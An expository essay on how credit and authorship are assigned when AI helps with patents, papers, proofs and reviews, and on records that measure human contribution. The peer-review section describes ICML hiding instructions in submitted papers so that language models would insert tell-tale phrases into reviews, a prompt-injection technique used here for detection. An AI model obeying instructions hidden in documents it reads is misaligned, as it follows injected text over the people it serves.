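The new guidance leaves room for both answers. On a generous reading, it is enough that the complete idea is now in her mind. The office cites an old Supreme Court decision about the telegraph, which held that Samuel Morse did not lose his rights as an inventor by getting information from books and men of science. But Morse used that information to form his own idea, whereas a chatbot can supply the whole invention. On a strict reading, the idea must also originate with her. The office's rule for plants supports this reading. To get a plant patent, a person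 must have helped create the plant as well as noticed that it was unique, and the office says this also applies when AI assists.

On the strict reading, the engineer could be worse off than in 2024, when a significant change to the chatbot's design might have been enough. She must now have conceived everything in the patent claim, including the parts the chatbot supplied.

Patent examiners will seldom have to choose between these readings, because the office presumes that the people named on an application are the inventors. The question is more likely to come up years later, when the engineer sues a competitor for copying the transaxle and the competitor challenges the patent. She will then need evidence of what she had in mind and when.

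### Four conditions for a scientific byline

A scientific paper contains data, analysis and text as well as ideas, and one person rarely produces them all. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) therefore sets four conditions for authorship, and each author must meet all of them. In *Authorship Without Writing*, Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) use these conditions to decide who is the author of a paper drafted by AI. The table shows what each condition mainly requires.

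| Condition | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analyzing or interpreting its data | Judgment or labor |
| Drafting the work, or reviewing it critically for important intellectual content | Labor or judgment |
| Final approval of the version for publication | Judgment, at least formally |
| Agreement to be accountable for all aspects of the work | Accountability |

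Someone who designs a study or interprets its results meets the first condition by judgment. Acquiring data can be mostly labor, so a person who copied meter readings for three weeks might also meet it. A person can meet the second condition either by drafting the paper, which is work that usually also takes a good deal of judgment, or by reviewing the draft critically, which doesn't require writing any of it.

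Like any endorsement, final approval doesn't show how much thought went into it. An author who has only read the title can send the same one-line email as one who has thought hard about the paper. Under the last condition, authors agree to make sure that someone investigates and resolves any question about the accuracy or integrity of the work, including parts they didn't do themselves.

Because an author must meet all four conditions, labor can help someone qualify but is not enough on its own, and neither is a willingness to take the blame. The person who copied the readings would also have to review the draft. The ICMJE asks research teams to give everyone who meets the first condition a chance to meet the others, because otherwise a lead researcher could exclude a junior colleague by never showing them the manuscript.

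The accountability condition is hard to take literally for large teams. Hurshman and colleagues mention a 2021 paper on COVID-19 vaccines with more than 15,000 coauthors, none of whom could have vouched for everything in it. They discuss the objection that the condition is too strong for medical research generally, and a weaker condition, that some human must be accountable for each part.

People who meet fewer than all four conditions belong in the acknowledgments. The ICMJE's examples include people who raised the money, provided general supervision of the research group, handled administration or corrected the language. A grant application can take months, and a paper may be unreadable until an editor has worked on it, so here again effort alone does not make someone an author. The rule also excludes from authorship some powerful people, such as a department head who has overseen a laboratory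 for years but did not contribute to the study.

### Describing who did what

A byline doesn't show what each author contributed, so many journals ask for a statement using CRediT, the Contributor Roles Taxonomy. It has fourteen roles: conceptualization, methodology, software, validation, formal analysis, investigation, resources, data curation, writing the original draft, reviewing and editing, visualization, supervision, project administration and funding acquisition. These roles describe work and aren't criteria for authorship. Funding acquisition is a role, for instance, but under the ICMJE rules raising money alone earns only an acknowledgment.

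CRediT labels can be uninformative. The CRediT statement in *Japan's regulations on the experimental use of wild-caught Japanese macaques* credits all seven authors with conceptualization, investigation, and reviewing and editing. Readers learn that one person wrote the first draft, but not who had the main idea or whether one author's objection changed the conclusion. The authors separately disclose that they used ChatGPT for translation and proofreading.

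In the general science journal *PNAS*, Kiermer and colleagues propose a broader reform based on transparency, credit and accountability. They compared the authorship guidelines of journals and research institutions and found that the recommendations varied widely. They recommend that research leaders discuss authorship early with everyone involved and describe the contributions openly. They also recommend that institutions harmonize their guidance, teach it, resolve disputes fairly and change how they assess researchers.

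Early discussion seems especially useful when a team works with AI. If nobody has agreed to check the model's analysis, each author may assume that another has checked it, and a statement written at submission can only record that nobody did. But the three principles don't set a minimum contribution. A team can openly acknowledge that one member typed a single prompt and still disagree about whether that member is an author.

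### When AI writes the paper

In 2024, Porsdam Mann and other researchers published guidelines in *Nature Machine Intelligence* for academic writing with language models. The University of Oxford's *New ethical framework to help navigate use of AI in academic research* lists the guidelines' three criteria. Humans must vet the text and guarantee its accuracy and integrity, contribute substantially to the work, and acknowledge how they used the model. The vetting criterion combines judgment with accountability. Whether a researcher deserves credit depends mostly on the second criterion, and a substantial contribution could mean many hours or one decisive idea. The macaque paper cites these guidelines for its translation and proofreading, where nobody would doubt that humans did enough.

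In *AUTOGEN*, Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023) trained versions of the language model GPT-3 on earlier publications by three of them, so that the models could produce academic prose and ideas in their style. According to Loi, in *The Journal of Prompt Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025; latest version June 2026), Porsdam Mann and colleagues thought that legitimate use required not only openness about such help but also a substantial human contribution and demanding evaluation of the AI's output.

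This last demand combines effort with judgment, since it requires researchers to evaluate the work and to spend effort doing so. It makes most sense if the effort serves as evidence that they evaluated the work, since nobody can check a long paper in a few seconds. If effort were itself a ground for credit, researchers who used a computer program to confirm a proof in minutes would, oddly, lose credit because the check took little effort, even though it made their work more reliable.

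### The senior-author analogy

Hurshman and colleagues argue that existing rules allow a person to be the author of a paper that AI wrote. They compare two professors. Smith gives Charlie, a junior researcher, the basic idea for a thesis, a rough structure and some citations. Charlie writes the draft, Smith criticizes it, Charlie revises it, and Smith checks the argument and the references before adding her name. Jones does the same with a language model instead of a junior researcher.

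Smith is the kind of senior author common in many sciences, who guides a project and vouches for it without necessarily writing any of the text. She meets all four ICMJE conditions. Jones has made the same contributions, so if Smith is an author, Jones is too. Anyone who rejects this must either find a relevant difference between them or deny that Smith is an author.

A rule that every author must write some of the words would exclude not only Smith but also thousands of people who collect and interpret data. Hurshman and colleagues accept that poetry is different, because finding the words is so much of the poet's work, and that a field could adopt such a rule. But a field that adopts it must apply it to human teams as well.

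Charlie, the junior researcher, gains training and perhaps a career from working with Smith, while the language model gains neither. Hurshman and colleagues reply that this may be a good reason to hire Charlie but doesn't affect whether Jones is an author. They add that some researchers can't afford to hire a junior researcher.

Another objection is that communication requires someone who intends to make their meaning understood, and a language model may have no intentions. On this view, a model's text might have no author. Hurshman and colleagues suggest that Jones supplies the intention when she reviews the text and accepts it as expressing what she wants to say.

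Responsibility is a more important difference. Smith can leave some of the checking to Charlie, who will have to answer for his own mistakes, but Jones can't share responsibility with a model. Hurshman and colleagues conclude that she may have to vouch for every part of the paper, which would make her more of an author than Smith. This is a good reply, but the analogy then covers only people who do the checking. The paper acknowledges that a user who submits a model's draft without reviewing it critically fails the second ICMJE condition.

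The analogy also has the awkward result that Smith is listed last on her paper, after Charlie, while Jones, who did the same work, is the sole author of hers. Hurshman and colleagues see this as some reason to list the language model as an author too, though they don't commit to doing so. It is at least a reason not to read too much into a sole byline, because even if Jones deserves to be an author, she hasn't earned all the credit that readers normally give a sole author.

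### Reporters and guarantors

Ryan (2026), in *The author as reporter of research advancing AI output*, thinks that a scholar who submits an AI-generated text under their own name makes a false or very misleading claim. Disclosing the AI's role doesn't fix this, in Ryan's view, because the scholar still didn't do the research. Ryan instead proposes a new type of article, the Research-Discovery Report. The scholar would be the author of a report on how they obtained the result, including the prompts, models and method, and would answer the reviewers' questions.

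This describes the scholar's role more accurately than an ordinary byline does, and it can reward real skill in knowing what to ask. But it requires rather light checking. Ryan asks scholars to check the parts that are easy to verify, such as references, and the serious mistakes in a theoretical paper are often elsewhere.

In *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship*, Schuklenk (2026) argues that editors should stay out of the dispute over authorship. He has edited the journal *Bioethics* for 25 years and now receives two or three full-length manuscripts a week from some individual authors. Editors can't find out who wrote a manuscript, he says, and never could. In his view, a journal needs a guarantor, an identifiable person who vouches that the claims are accurate and the sources genuine, and who faces professional consequences if they aren't. Funders and hiring committees can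 investigate who deserves the credit.

A guarantor is probably enough for a journal that only wants to know who is accountable. But a hiring committee has even less evidence than the editor about how a candidate worked, and it has traditionally relied on the journal's byline. Schuklenk's proposal also depends on peer reviewers having enough time to judge the content, which is less likely when manuscripts arrive at the rate he describes.

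### Contested standards

Loi doubts that a single standard applies, at least in ethics research. Some philosophers care only about whether an argument is sound, not where it came from. Others, in a tradition that runs from Socrates to Kierkegaard and Nietzsche, regard the thinker's own engagement as part of what philosophy is. A journal that evaluates only the finished argument favors the first view, perhaps unintentionally. Loi proposes that authors document how they worked with AI so that readers can apply their own standards.

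Loi's paper is itself a test case, because language models drafted passages of it under Loi's direction. Loi published records of how the text developed, and admits approving a reading of the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre without the specialist knowledge needed to defend it against scholars. A reader who thinks authors must understand everything they endorse can cite that admission to deny Loi full credit for the passage.

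Loi confines the argument to complex work in ethics and says the case for openness in the empirical sciences is different. Even in ethics, institutions still have to choose a standard when people disagree about standards. A committee with a single job to fill has to decide whether Loi's paper counts, and documentation gives it better evidence but not a standard for deciding.

Researchers also disagree about whether disclosure should be required. Hosseini, Gordijn and colleagues once supported mandatory disclosure, partly to stop researchers from taking credit for a machine's work. In *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary* (2025), they say they now believe the case for it has moved away from those original reasons. Loi doubts that a simple mandate will work because disclosure can damage a reputation. Authors have the most to lose on their most important papers,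 so readers may learn the least about how AI was used in those papers.

Loi finds further evidence of disagreement in *Death, authorship, and generative AI*, a 2026 editorial by Earp, Porsdam Mann, Sawai and Wangmo for *JME Practical Bioethics*. The editorial lists five conceptions of authorship (composition, ideation, direction, sustained engagement and accountability) and invites commentators to argue for one. Schuklenk's article is a reply to it.

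Composition, or writing the words, is close to the copyright criterion of control over expression. Ideation is judgment about what to say, and direction is judgment about where the work should go. Sustained engagement is closest to effort, though a person may stay engaged for months because the work keeps requiring decisions. Jones would be an author by ideation, direction and accountability, but not by composition. Whether she qualifies by sustained engagement depends on how long she spent with the drafts.

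### Who deserves credit for an AI's proof?

Mathematics is a good test of these views because a theorem can be correct no matter who understands it. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt for each. On December 2, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

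The human work left in such cases is giving the model the problem, checking the proof and explaining it to other people. In *From Formulation to Articulation*, Tian and Narayanan (2026) classify 24 recent results in information theory (the mathematics of communication and data compression) by who formulated the problem, how AI helped solve it, who verified the solution and who wrote the explanation.

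A person who copies a famous conjecture into a prompt deserves very little credit. They didn't think of the question or direct the solution, and almost anyone could have typed the same prompt. If formulating the question deserves credit, it should go to whoever posed the conjecture. One manuscript in OpenAI's collection proves the Courtade–Kumar conjecture, which says that no yes-or-no fact about a string of random bits reveals more about a noisy copy of the string than the value of one of the bits does. Thomas Courtade and Gowtham Kumar posed the conjecture years before the model proved it.

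Choosing the problem can involve more judgment than this. Humans had formulated or selected the main question in all 24 of Tian and Narayanan's entries. In one, the mathematician Chandra Nair suggested using AI to search for a counterexample to the idea that Marton's inner bound, a 1979 result about sending information to two receivers, is always the best possible. The search succeeded. Nair and a colleague, Amin Gohari, also guided the work and checked technical parts of it, but the paper lists three other people as its authors and describes Nair's suggestion in the acknowledgments. Nair may not have wanted authorship, but he would have had a good claim to it on the ideation view.

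The person who checks a proof earns credit for making it trustworthy, but not for discovering it. Tian and Narayanan argue that human verification doesn't change where an argument came from. They distinguish proofs that nobody has fully checked from those checked by the authors, by an independent expert or by a proof assistant, a program that verifies each logical step. In each of two papers he developed with substantial help from AI, Vincent Tan stated that he had independently verified every mathematical statement and proof, a claim to credit that others can question him about.

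Dimitris Papailiopoulos used AI agents to estimate how much information can get through a channel that randomly deletes bits. The agents developed the arguments, reviewed one another's proofs and drafted the manuscript, while Papailiopoulos posed the question and steered the work. That role gives him a claim to authorship, but the claim is weaker on accountability. He has said that he did not fully understand the proof, so he can withdraw the paper if someone finds a mistake but can't fully defend the proof himself. Tian and Narayanan regard the result as provisional.

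Proof assistants take over much of the checker's work. About 45 percent of OpenAI's manuscripts came with computer-checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the theorem in the paper, which can be difficult. The code also covers only what someone has formalized. The code for the Courtade–Kumar result includes the main theorem, but Tian and Narayanan found no record that a person or computer had fully checked a related manuscript on the Hellinger conjecture. Nobody earns credit for checking that manuscript until someone completes the check.

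Explaining a result can deserve credit of its own. In one of the 24 entries, a language model found a proof about entropy, a measure of uncertainty, under a researcher's guidance. The researcher then simplified the argument, made it self-contained and wrote the paper. Such work can expose a missing assumption, and it lets other mathematicians use the idea. Tian and Narayanan found no substantial human rewriting of the two OpenAI manuscripts they examined, so those proofs may still need explaining. They expect that, as AI makes more discoveries, credit for being first may matter less and credit for formulating, checking and explaining may matter more.

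Claude's signature is fairly accurate if a byline should name whoever found the argument. The ICMJE rules would not allow it, because Claude can't take responsibility for the paper. Anthropic's researchers could, since they confirmed the argument, but a paper signed by Claude doesn't tell readers which of them to ask. Someone must also be able to correct errors. Because of a sign error, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts in its collection a day after releasing them, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The model could not have withdrawn them, but an organization can correct the record without any individual having earned credit for the proof.

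### Why not use percentages?

Tian and Narayanan reject describing a paper as 30 percent human and 70 percent AI because the numbers mean nothing until someone specifies what they measure. Measuring hours, words, proof steps, originality or importance can produce different percentages, and some of these measures are highly subjective. The accounting professor Tzachi Zach had the same problem with an essay he wrote with Claude. He reports in *Who wrote this?* that the AI typed roughly three quarters of the words, but humans caused 87 percent of the changes.

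A deeper problem is that contributions depend on one another. Suppose a person reduces a theorem to a simpler claim, an AI system proves the claim in half a page, and the person uses it to finish a 40-page proof. The theorem needs all three steps. If we measure each step by what would be lost without it, each gets 100 percent of the credit, for a total of 300 percent. If we measure by length, the AI contributed about 1 percent, although it may have overcome the only real obstacle. Tian and Narayanan therefore recommend describing the important parts of a paper and how AI contributed to each. They note that a short lemma may deserve prominent disclosure.

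A single percentage can also hide differences between parts of the same paper. Hessam Mahdavifar and Ahmad Beirami published another proof of the Courtade–Kumar conjecture and some extensions of it. For the proof, AI systems worked out the argument while the authors gave broad guidance and feedback. For the extensions, the authors chose the constructions and computational questions themselves and interpreted the evidence.

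A journal could reasonably ask how many of a paper's proofs a human has checked, because that question has a definite answer. But it is a mistake to treat such a number as a share of the credit.

### Detecting AI use in peer review

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) has tried to enforce a rule about AI use on its peer reviewers, many of whom also submit papers. For its 2026 meeting, some reviewers worked under a policy that banned language models, and others under one that allowed limited help. The organizers hid an instruction in the submitted papers, where human readers would not notice it, for language models to include two phrases, drawn at random from a long list, in any review they wrote. In March 2026, the organizers rejected 497 papers because an author of each had agreed to review without AI and then turned in a review that contained the phrases.

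A phrase hidden in a paper that turns up in a review is much better evidence of AI use than the output of a program that guesses from the style of a text. Schuklenk points out that such programs are unreliable, that light editing can defeat them and that they have wrongly flagged the prose of non-native English speakers as machine-written. Zach recorded the history of an essay and then ran it through one of these programs, Pangram, which put its AI content at 18 percent, although Claude had typed about 72 percent of the words. A hidden phrase avoids most of these problems, but it catches only people who give the paper to a model and then leave the phrase in the review.

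The rejections are defensible as a penalty for breaking an agreement, but they had nothing to do with the quality of the rejected papers, and they also affected coauthors who may have known nothing about the reviews. The method also doesn't show whether a reviewer exercised judgment. The hidden phrases would catch a reviewer who studied a paper for hours, asked a model to write up the objections and checked each of them, as well as one who uploaded the paper unread and submitted an unowned judgment, in Ye's sense. They would miss a reviewer who skimmed the abstract and typed three vague paragraphs by hand.

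## What records of the work can show

The phrases hidden in ICML's papers could reveal only that a reviewer had used a language model. A process record, a log of prompts, drafts, edits and decisions kept while someone works, can reveal much more. Ben's word processor could store every keystroke and every version of his report, and the AI service could store his messages to the model. An institution deciding whether to credit him would still have to work out whether each record reflects effort, judgment or neither.

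### Time, keystrokes and edits

A time log measures effort only if the person was working throughout the time recorded. Ten minutes logged on a second draft may include a phone call. A keystroke replay shows the typing in order, so a reviewer can tell a paragraph that developed through false starts from one that was pasted in whole. But the reviewer can't tell from the replay whether the writer spent a forty-second pause thinking hard or doing something unrelated.

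Edit distance is the smallest number of changes that turns one text into another. Translation researchers use it to study post-editing, the correction of machine translations. A common version counts the words or phrases that the editor inserted, deleted, replaced or moved, and divides that count by the length of the corrected text. Suppose a draft says "Water losses rose because the old pipes leaked more", and Ben corrects the ending to "the new meters detected more". That replaces three of the nine words, or 33 percent of the sentence and 0.15 percent of a 2,000-word report. If he instead wrote "Last year the utility lost more water, since its aging pipes leaked worse", he would change almost every word without correcting the mistake.

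Translation researchers measure time, typing and mental work separately. In *Comparing human perceptions of post-editing effort with post-editing operations*, Koponen (2012) looked for sentences where the typing and the mental work differed, using English news machine-translated into Spanish. Three professional translators had rated how much correction each sentence needed, and Koponen compared their ratings with the edits that someone then made.

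In 37 sentences, the raters thought at least half the text needed changing, but the edit rate was 33 percent or less. These sentences averaged about 40 words and punctuation marks, compared with 19 in sentences that had similar edit rates but looked easy. Editors also moved more of the words in them (24 percent compared with 15). An editor has to understand the whole sentence to see that a phrase belongs elsewhere, but moving it takes one cut and one paste. In another 35 sentences, the raters expected to change at most a quarter of the text, but the edit rate was at least 45 percent. Many of those edits only changed the form of a word, such as the ending of an adjective, which takes typing but little thought.

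The sample was small, and a rating of how much correction a sentence needs is only indirect evidence of how hard someone thought about it. But other research suggests the same. *Assessing MT with measures of PE effort* cites research that found only weak correlations among the three kinds of effort. Koponen, Aziz and colleagues suggest in *Post-editing time as a measure of cognitive effort* that time reflects some of the mental work that edit counts miss.

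A high edit count can also reflect the editor's inexperience or the quality of the draft. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) compared translators with experts in language technology, and the technology experts' edit scores were more than 10 points higher. One possible reason is that translators are familiar with post-editing and follow its established guidelines, so they may know better what to leave alone. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?*, 30 beginners edited AI-written narration that describes videos to blind viewers, and they deleted and rewrote more when the draft was worse. They also adjusted the timing of the narration, which comparing texts doesn't show, so the researchers built an index that covers timing, playback and voice as well as wording. The beginners still left some subtle inaccuracies in place, so all this editing didn't guarantee careful checking.

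Edit distance is an especially poor measure of Ben's contribution. He typed no corrections, so the distance between the model's second draft and his finished report is zero. The distance between the first and second drafts is large, but the model typed all of those changes.

### Counting bits

*Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents a measure of how much of an output the person's input accounts for. The measure comes from information theory, in which less likely events carry more information. An event with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits, so the result of a coin toss carries 1 bit, and an event with one chance in 1,024 carries 10. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Adding up the bits for all the tokens gives the text's self-information, *I*(*y*).

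The next step is to repeat the calculation with the person's input *x* in front of the model. The text is usually less surprising now, and the bits that remain are *I*(*y*|*x*). The difference between the two totals is the mutual information between input and output. The human contribution φ is this difference as a share of the original total:

φ = (*I*(*y*) − *I*(*y*|*x*)) / *I*(*y*).

Suppose a text takes 1,000 bits to encode without the person's input and 700 bits once that input is known. The input accounts for 300 bits, so the human share is 30 percent. The share would be much higher if the person had written the whole text and asked the model only to polish it, and much lower if they had supplied only a title.

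To test the measure, Xie and colleagues collected 2,000 texts of each of four kinds: abstracts of scientific papers, news articles, patent abstracts and poems. They had language models write new versions from the full text, a summary, the title or (except for poems) only the subject. Scores generally decreased in that order. Three people then judged which case in each of 1,500 pairs had more human contribution, and the measure agreed with them 95.93 percent of the time. The test included only pairs whose scores differed by more than 10 percentage points, which somewhat inflates that figure. In real conversations with ChatGPT, one request to edit a text scored 92.86 percent and one request for creative writing scored 16.14 percent.

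The paper also offers an estimate for cases where the input is unknown. It assumes that a model given the right input would have predicted the text fairly well, for example with an average probability of at least 0.65 per token, which corresponds to at most about 0.62 bits per token. In a text of 1,000 tokens and 2,000 bits, the model could then account for at most 620 bits, so at least 1,380 bits, or 69 percent, must have come from a person. This estimate agreed with the human judges on 92.87 percent of the same pairs. However, it credits a person with anything the model predicts poorly, and it gives a low score to someone who writes plain, predictable prose without help. For very predictable texts, the estimate falls below zero.

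### Do bits measure importance?

Choosing one of *N* options conveys at most log₂ *N* bits. Choosing one of 624 images, the number of prompts in Allen's case, conveys at most about 9.3 bits, while a one-megabyte image file contains 8 million. By this count, selection contributes almost nothing, and it contributes no more when the person carefully compares all 624 images than when they pick one without looking.

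Ben's correction has the same problem. If his remark about the meters contains 50 bits, it can account for at most about 50 bits of the report, even though it replaced the main conclusion. His acceptance of the second draft, a choice between yes and no, conveys at most 1 bit. But if he supplies 10,000 random digits for an appendix, his measured contribution grows by about 33,000 bits.

The measure estimates how far the input determined the particular words, not how much effort or judgment went into the work. This makes it closest to the copyright test of control over expression. A teacher could reasonably use it to find out whether an essay was based on a student's detailed notes or only on its title. Xie and colleagues warn against equating informational contribution with creativity or originality, and note that selecting and editing AI output may matter for copyright.

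### Tracing goals and small decisions

CoTrace, the software behind Kim and colleagues' figures on goal-shaping, comes closer to recording judgment. It traces who introduced each requirement and records when someone revises or deletes one. It uses a language model to label each action in the conversation as shaping a goal, carrying it out or doing something else. It also looks for earlier actions that led to a requirement, even if the other party stated it.

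In Ben's conversation, CoTrace should find a new requirement that the explanation account for the new meters. The model's faulty draft prompted Ben to create this requirement, and the model then carried it out. This describes what happened far better than a word count. In the 638 real conversations, models did 96 to 99 percent of the execution, so a measure based on it would have given the users almost no credit.

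A language model assigns the labels, but manual checks found them more than 90 percent accurate. A more serious limitation is that the software relies on the words and actions recorded in the log. In academic writing tasks, chatbots contributed 33 percent of the requirements and AI agents only 5 percent. Kim and colleagues conclude that agents take less initiative in shaping goals. But in a simulation, requiring assistants to send a message before each tool use raised their share of the requirements from 24.5 to 42.9 percent. Some of the gap may therefore exist because agents settle details without stating a requirement that the software can count.

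The scores also don't show which requirements mattered. In the simulations, the number of requirements was practically uncorrelated with the quality of the result. A person could add twenty trivial requirements about fonts and headings and appear to have shaped the work a great deal.

Still, this kind of record can help people reassess how much a person or an AI contributed. The two graduate students who reviewed the logs of students' AI use said that reading raw logs took a long time or drew their attention mostly to the beginning. After they used CoTrace, in three of four cases they changed their estimate of how much the student had relied on AI. In another test, ten people who had planned a trip with a language model rated their own contribution to carrying out the work 1.8 points lower on a five-point scale after seeing the analysis. Kim and colleagues caution that the scores on the screen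 may have swayed the participants.

### Mapping the edits to an image

The image-editing tool in *Who Shaped What?* attaches each edit's history to the part of the picture it affected, a method the study calls spatial provenance. A heat map colors each region by how much the user interacted with the AI about it. A viewer can point to a bright red patch and read the suggestions, messages and previews behind it.

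The colors need careful reading because the tool ranks regions against others in the same session. If a picture has only two scored regions, with 5 and 6 recorded actions, they appear at opposite ends of the scale. The tool also automatically gives the highest score to any change that a user starts by painting over an area with the brush.

One participant used the brush to change a person in the picture, and the map marked that region as strongly human. The participant agreed that the map showed where they had worked, but the AI had decided the pattern of the clothes, the length of the hair and the position of the accessories. A more detailed map wouldn't separate the user's decision from the AI's, because they apply to the same part of the picture.

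The history was more useful as an aid to memory. Six of the 20 participants reconsidered something they had overlooked, or where an idea had come from. One had credited some buildings mostly to the AI, but decided the work was shared after rereading their own comments about the buildings. But the participant who had given up on the road still credited it to the AI after recalling another request they had made about it.

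### Felt authorship and memory

An institution could ask people what they contributed instead of checking logs, which would work if their sense of authorship matched what they did. In *Authorship Drift*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) compared the two in an experiment with 302 people who wrote a short argumentative essay with a language model. Before each prompt, participants rated how confident they were that they could finish the essay alone and how much they trusted the model. On average, confidence fell by 0.115 points per exchange on a seven-point scale, and trust rose by 0.111.

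Park and colleagues measured actual authorship by comparing the essay with text that came from the model, using shared three-word sequences and similarity of meaning. They measured felt authorship by asking participants how much they felt like the author and how much control they had over the writing. The 83 participants whose confidence declined had used more of the model's material and felt less like authors than the 171 whose confidence stayed stable. Felt and actual authorship mostly fell together, so the study offers little evidence of a gap between them.

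The 33 participants who lost confidence and then recovered it felt less ownership than the stable group, but the overlap between their essays and the model's text was not significantly different. This is weak evidence of a gap between felt ownership and actual authorship, since with so few people the study could easily have been too small to detect a difference in overlap. "Actual authorship" here also refers only to wording, so a participant who thought of the argument and let the model phrase it could score low despite having made the main decision.

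The experiment also shows why the content of prompts is more useful than their number. Participants with declining confidence asked the model to edit their text more often than the stable group did, while those whose confidence recovered asked for feedback more often than those whose confidence kept declining. A request for feedback leaves the writer to decide what to change, although it doesn't show that the writer decided well. Someone who only counted prompts would miss the difference between that request and "fix this".

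In *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025), 184 people thought of solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean and wrote a sentence about each, with or without a chatbot at each stage. A week later, they tried to remember where the ideas and sentences had come from. Memory was worst when the human and the AI had divided the work. When the AI had supplied the idea and the person had written the sentence, the odds of correctly identifying the source of the idea were 95 percent lower than when the person had done both. When the person had supplied the idea and the AI had helped with the sentence, the odds were 86 percent lower.

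If someone was right 95 percent of the time about work done alone, which is odds of 19 to 1, a 95 percent reduction in those odds would leave them right about half the time. Participants also overestimated their accuracy, by 12 percent for ideas and 6 percent for sentences. A person who claims an AI's idea as their own may therefore be sincere. People can also mistakenly attribute their own ideas to the AI and lose credit for them.

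### Gaming the record

People have an incentive to inflate any record that determines credit, as they do with prompt counts. The table lists what each kind of record mostly captures and an easy way to inflate it.

| Record | What it mostly captures | How to inflate it |
|---|---|---|
| Time log | Effort, if the person was working | Leave the document open |
| Keystroke replay | Effort | Retype an AI's text from another screen |
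| Prompt count | Very little of either | Have an agent send the prompts |
| Edit distance | Typing effort | Replace words with synonyms |
| Mutual information | Neither, but the input's influence on the wording | Paste in text from another AI system |
| Goal-level attribution | Judgments that someone stated | State another system's suggestion as one's own requirement |
| Spatial provenance | Activity, and some judgment | Start every change with the brush |

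Xie and colleagues found that their measure withstood two attempts to manipulate it, but they expect more sophisticated attempts. Combining records makes cheating harder. A keystroke replay, for example, would show that Ben pasted his supposedly original notes all at once. But no record covers what happens outside the software that keeps it. Park and colleagues couldn't tell whether some participants had used other AI tools during the experiment, and someone with a second model on a phone can get around most of the records in the table.

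Institutions could respond by recording everything, but this has drawbacks even for honest people. A full keystroke replay shows an employer the sentences Ben deleted, his breaks and how slowly he types. If he goes for a walk and works out the problem with the meters, he appears to have done nothing for half an hour. Observation can also change the work. In the essay experiment, 19.2 percent of participants said that the repeated ratings distracted them or made them more mindful of their choices, and those ratings were far less intrusive than a camera or a keystroke log. An employee who expects a manager to read every prompt may avoid asking the model a basic question, even though people often find mistakes by asking one. Kim and colleagues recommend their software only where people have consented to the use of their logs.

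### Records that resist invention

A small record can be better evidence than a complete one. For Ben's correction, three items are enough: the first draft, the message in which he rejected it and explained why, and the second draft. They allow a version of the counterfactual test, because the first draft shows what the report would have said without him. He also gave his reason before the new text existed, so he can't have invented it to fit the result. If the AI service keeps a dated copy of the message, he can't easily rewrite it later.

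Ben could fake this record by asking for a draft with an obvious mistake and then correcting it. Doing so without help would still take some competence, because he would have to know what the mistake was and why it was wrong. If another AI system supplied the correction, a colleague who asks him about the meters has a fair chance of finding out.

Explanations written afterwards are less reliable than records made during the work. In *Who Shaped What?*, the researchers could not verify whether participants had formed the intentions they described in interviews before expressing them in the software. Zindulka and colleagues found that after a week, people may not remember whose idea they are explaining. Original records, which the Beijing court wanted in the cat pendant case, avoid both problems. A short note made at the time would be less work than a full history.

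The decision to accept AI output remains the hardest to document, since Ben can write "checked, looks fine" in two seconds whether or not he checked anything. A more useful note would name a figure, the meter data he compared it with and the result. Someone else could then repeat the comparison, but would learn only about the figures Ben chose to check.

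## What the law asks of a human who oversees an AI decision

Carla, a loan officer, writes "checked, looks fine" under an AI system's recommendation to refuse a loan. The applicant's legal rights can depend on whether that note is true, because several laws restrict decisions that a machine makes alone but exempt those in which a human was really involved. The bank therefore has a reason to have a person sign off on the decision, and the cheapest way is to have someone sign without looking. Lawmakers and regulators try to prevent this by asking for meaningful human involvement.

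### Token involvement under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a loan, a welfare benefit or citizenship can have such effects. Although Article 22 is worded as a right, it is a general prohibition, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

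Article 22 makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. If Carla really makes the decision herself, Article 22 doesn't apply, though the rest of the GDPR does.

Under guidelines that European regulators adopted in 2018, a company can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", for example by having someone routinely apply the machine's result without any actual influence on it. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

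AEPD's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, a checklist from Spain's data protection authority, gives more detailed conditions for human intervention to count. A prison officer who carries out a parole decision has no authority over the algorithm's prediction that the prisoner will reoffend, so the officer's presence doesn't count. A reviewer who has authority may still be afraid to use it because the employer limits or penalizes disagreements. The reviewer must be able to step in before the decision takes effect, which may be impossible if the machine refuses a passenger just before a flight leaves. The reviewer also needs enough time. Someone who must check 100 reports of 100 pages every day would have to read and analyze about 21 pages a minute.

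Article 22 may become easier to satisfy under a GDPR reform that EU governments are negotiating. According to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a compromise text from April 2026 would keep the article's prohibition but clarify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Companies could then use the contract exception more confidently and would have less need to claim that a human decided. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the governments agreed on a negotiating position in October, but talks must wait until the European Parliament settles its own.

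### When the score decides

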